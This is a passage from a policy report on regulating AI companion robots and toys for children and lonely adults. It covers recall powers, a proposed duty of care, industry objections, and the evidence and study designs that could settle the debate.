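American regulators may lack the power to recall a robot for causing psychological harm. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that handles most recalls of such products, has said its authority doesn't extend to psychological or emotional harm. The commission could therefore act if a robot's battery caught fire, but not if the robot only caused a child emotional distress. EU product safety law is broader, and its preamble mentions risks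 to mental health from connected products.

A recall could also do harm, because children who are attached to a robot may grieve if they have to give it back. Moxie's owners faced a similar loss when the robot's maker ran out of money. Regulators could often avoid this by ordering the company to fix the software and let families keep the robot.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to act before products reach children. It proposes a legal duty of care. Companies would have to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results, and families could sue companies that breached this duty. The group's example is Character.AI, a chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing claims over several teenagers' suicides. Another company will probably keep using the technology under licence.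 The case also shows the limits of lawsuits, since a bankrupt company may be unable to pay, and many robot makers are small.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), supports some regulation of chatbots but opposes bans, universal age checks and legal time limits. Under ITIF's proposal, parents would set a "child flag" once on a device, and apps would have to respect it. ITIF also favours parental controls and specific rules on conversations about suicide. A flag works well for a child's own robot, but a robot shared by the whole family would also need to identify who was speaking.

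Businesses also argue that lawmakers are moving too fast to learn from the laws they pass. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained in May 2026 that the state was adding a second law before the attorney general had enforced the first, which was less than six months old.

Another worry is that restrictions will hurt the people who most need company. The therapist in TechRadar's article on China's rules thought that being accepted "even by a machine" could be meaningful. The California committee's analysis cites research in which about 12% of companion chatbot users had turned to them out of loneliness. New York's law protects children, but if a housebound 85-year-old can't complete an age check, her robot could no longer remember her family or ask how she feels.

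### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Almost everyone in this debate wants a robot to respond properly to a suicidal child. They disagree about three questions, each partly factual: whether safeguards can make these products safe enough for children, whether regulators can find the dangerous ones before they do harm, and how much people lose when a product is restricted or withdrawn.

Repeated independent tests would help with the first, and they can continue during California's ban because AI toys will remain legal in many other states. If most toys passed year after year, including in long conversations, the case for bans would weaken. If manufacturers kept failing tests they had already failed, as the maker of the Alilo bunny did, ITIF's reliance on targeted safeguards and parents would look too optimistic.

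Records of serious incidents could help decide whether a duty of care or recalls should take priority. Investigators would ask whether a reasonable test before sale would have revealed the fault behind each incident. If such tests would usually have revealed the fault, testing before sale deserves priority. If most faults appeared only after an update or months of use, regulators would need the power to recall or correct robots already in people's homes.

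The reports that current laws require won't answer these questions. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, and Hawaii will require similar reports from 2028. Neither state requires companies to report how many people used the product or what happened to them. A high number of referrals could mean that a robot upsets its users, that it attracts people who are already unwell, or that it detects distress well. From 2028, California's attorney general will publish a yearly report on the child safety audits, but the audits will stay confidential.

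Comparing children in California with children elsewhere would probably not reveal any effect of the ban on AI toys. If 5% of children would have owned an AI toy without the ban, and the toys would have made those children lonelier by 0.3 standard deviations, average loneliness across all children would differ by only 0.015 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 70,000 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Following children who own the toys, ideally in a randomised trial, would require far fewer participants.

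New York is a better place to study adults. Before S9051B takes effect in January, researchers could recruit older people who already have companion robots, then record who completes the age check, who gives up and who keeps using the robot in its restricted version. They would measure loneliness and contact with friends in each group, and among robot owners in a state without such a law. If people who lost the robot's memory and expressions of affection became lonelier and stayed that way, New York would have a reason to make the age check easier for them or exempt them from it.
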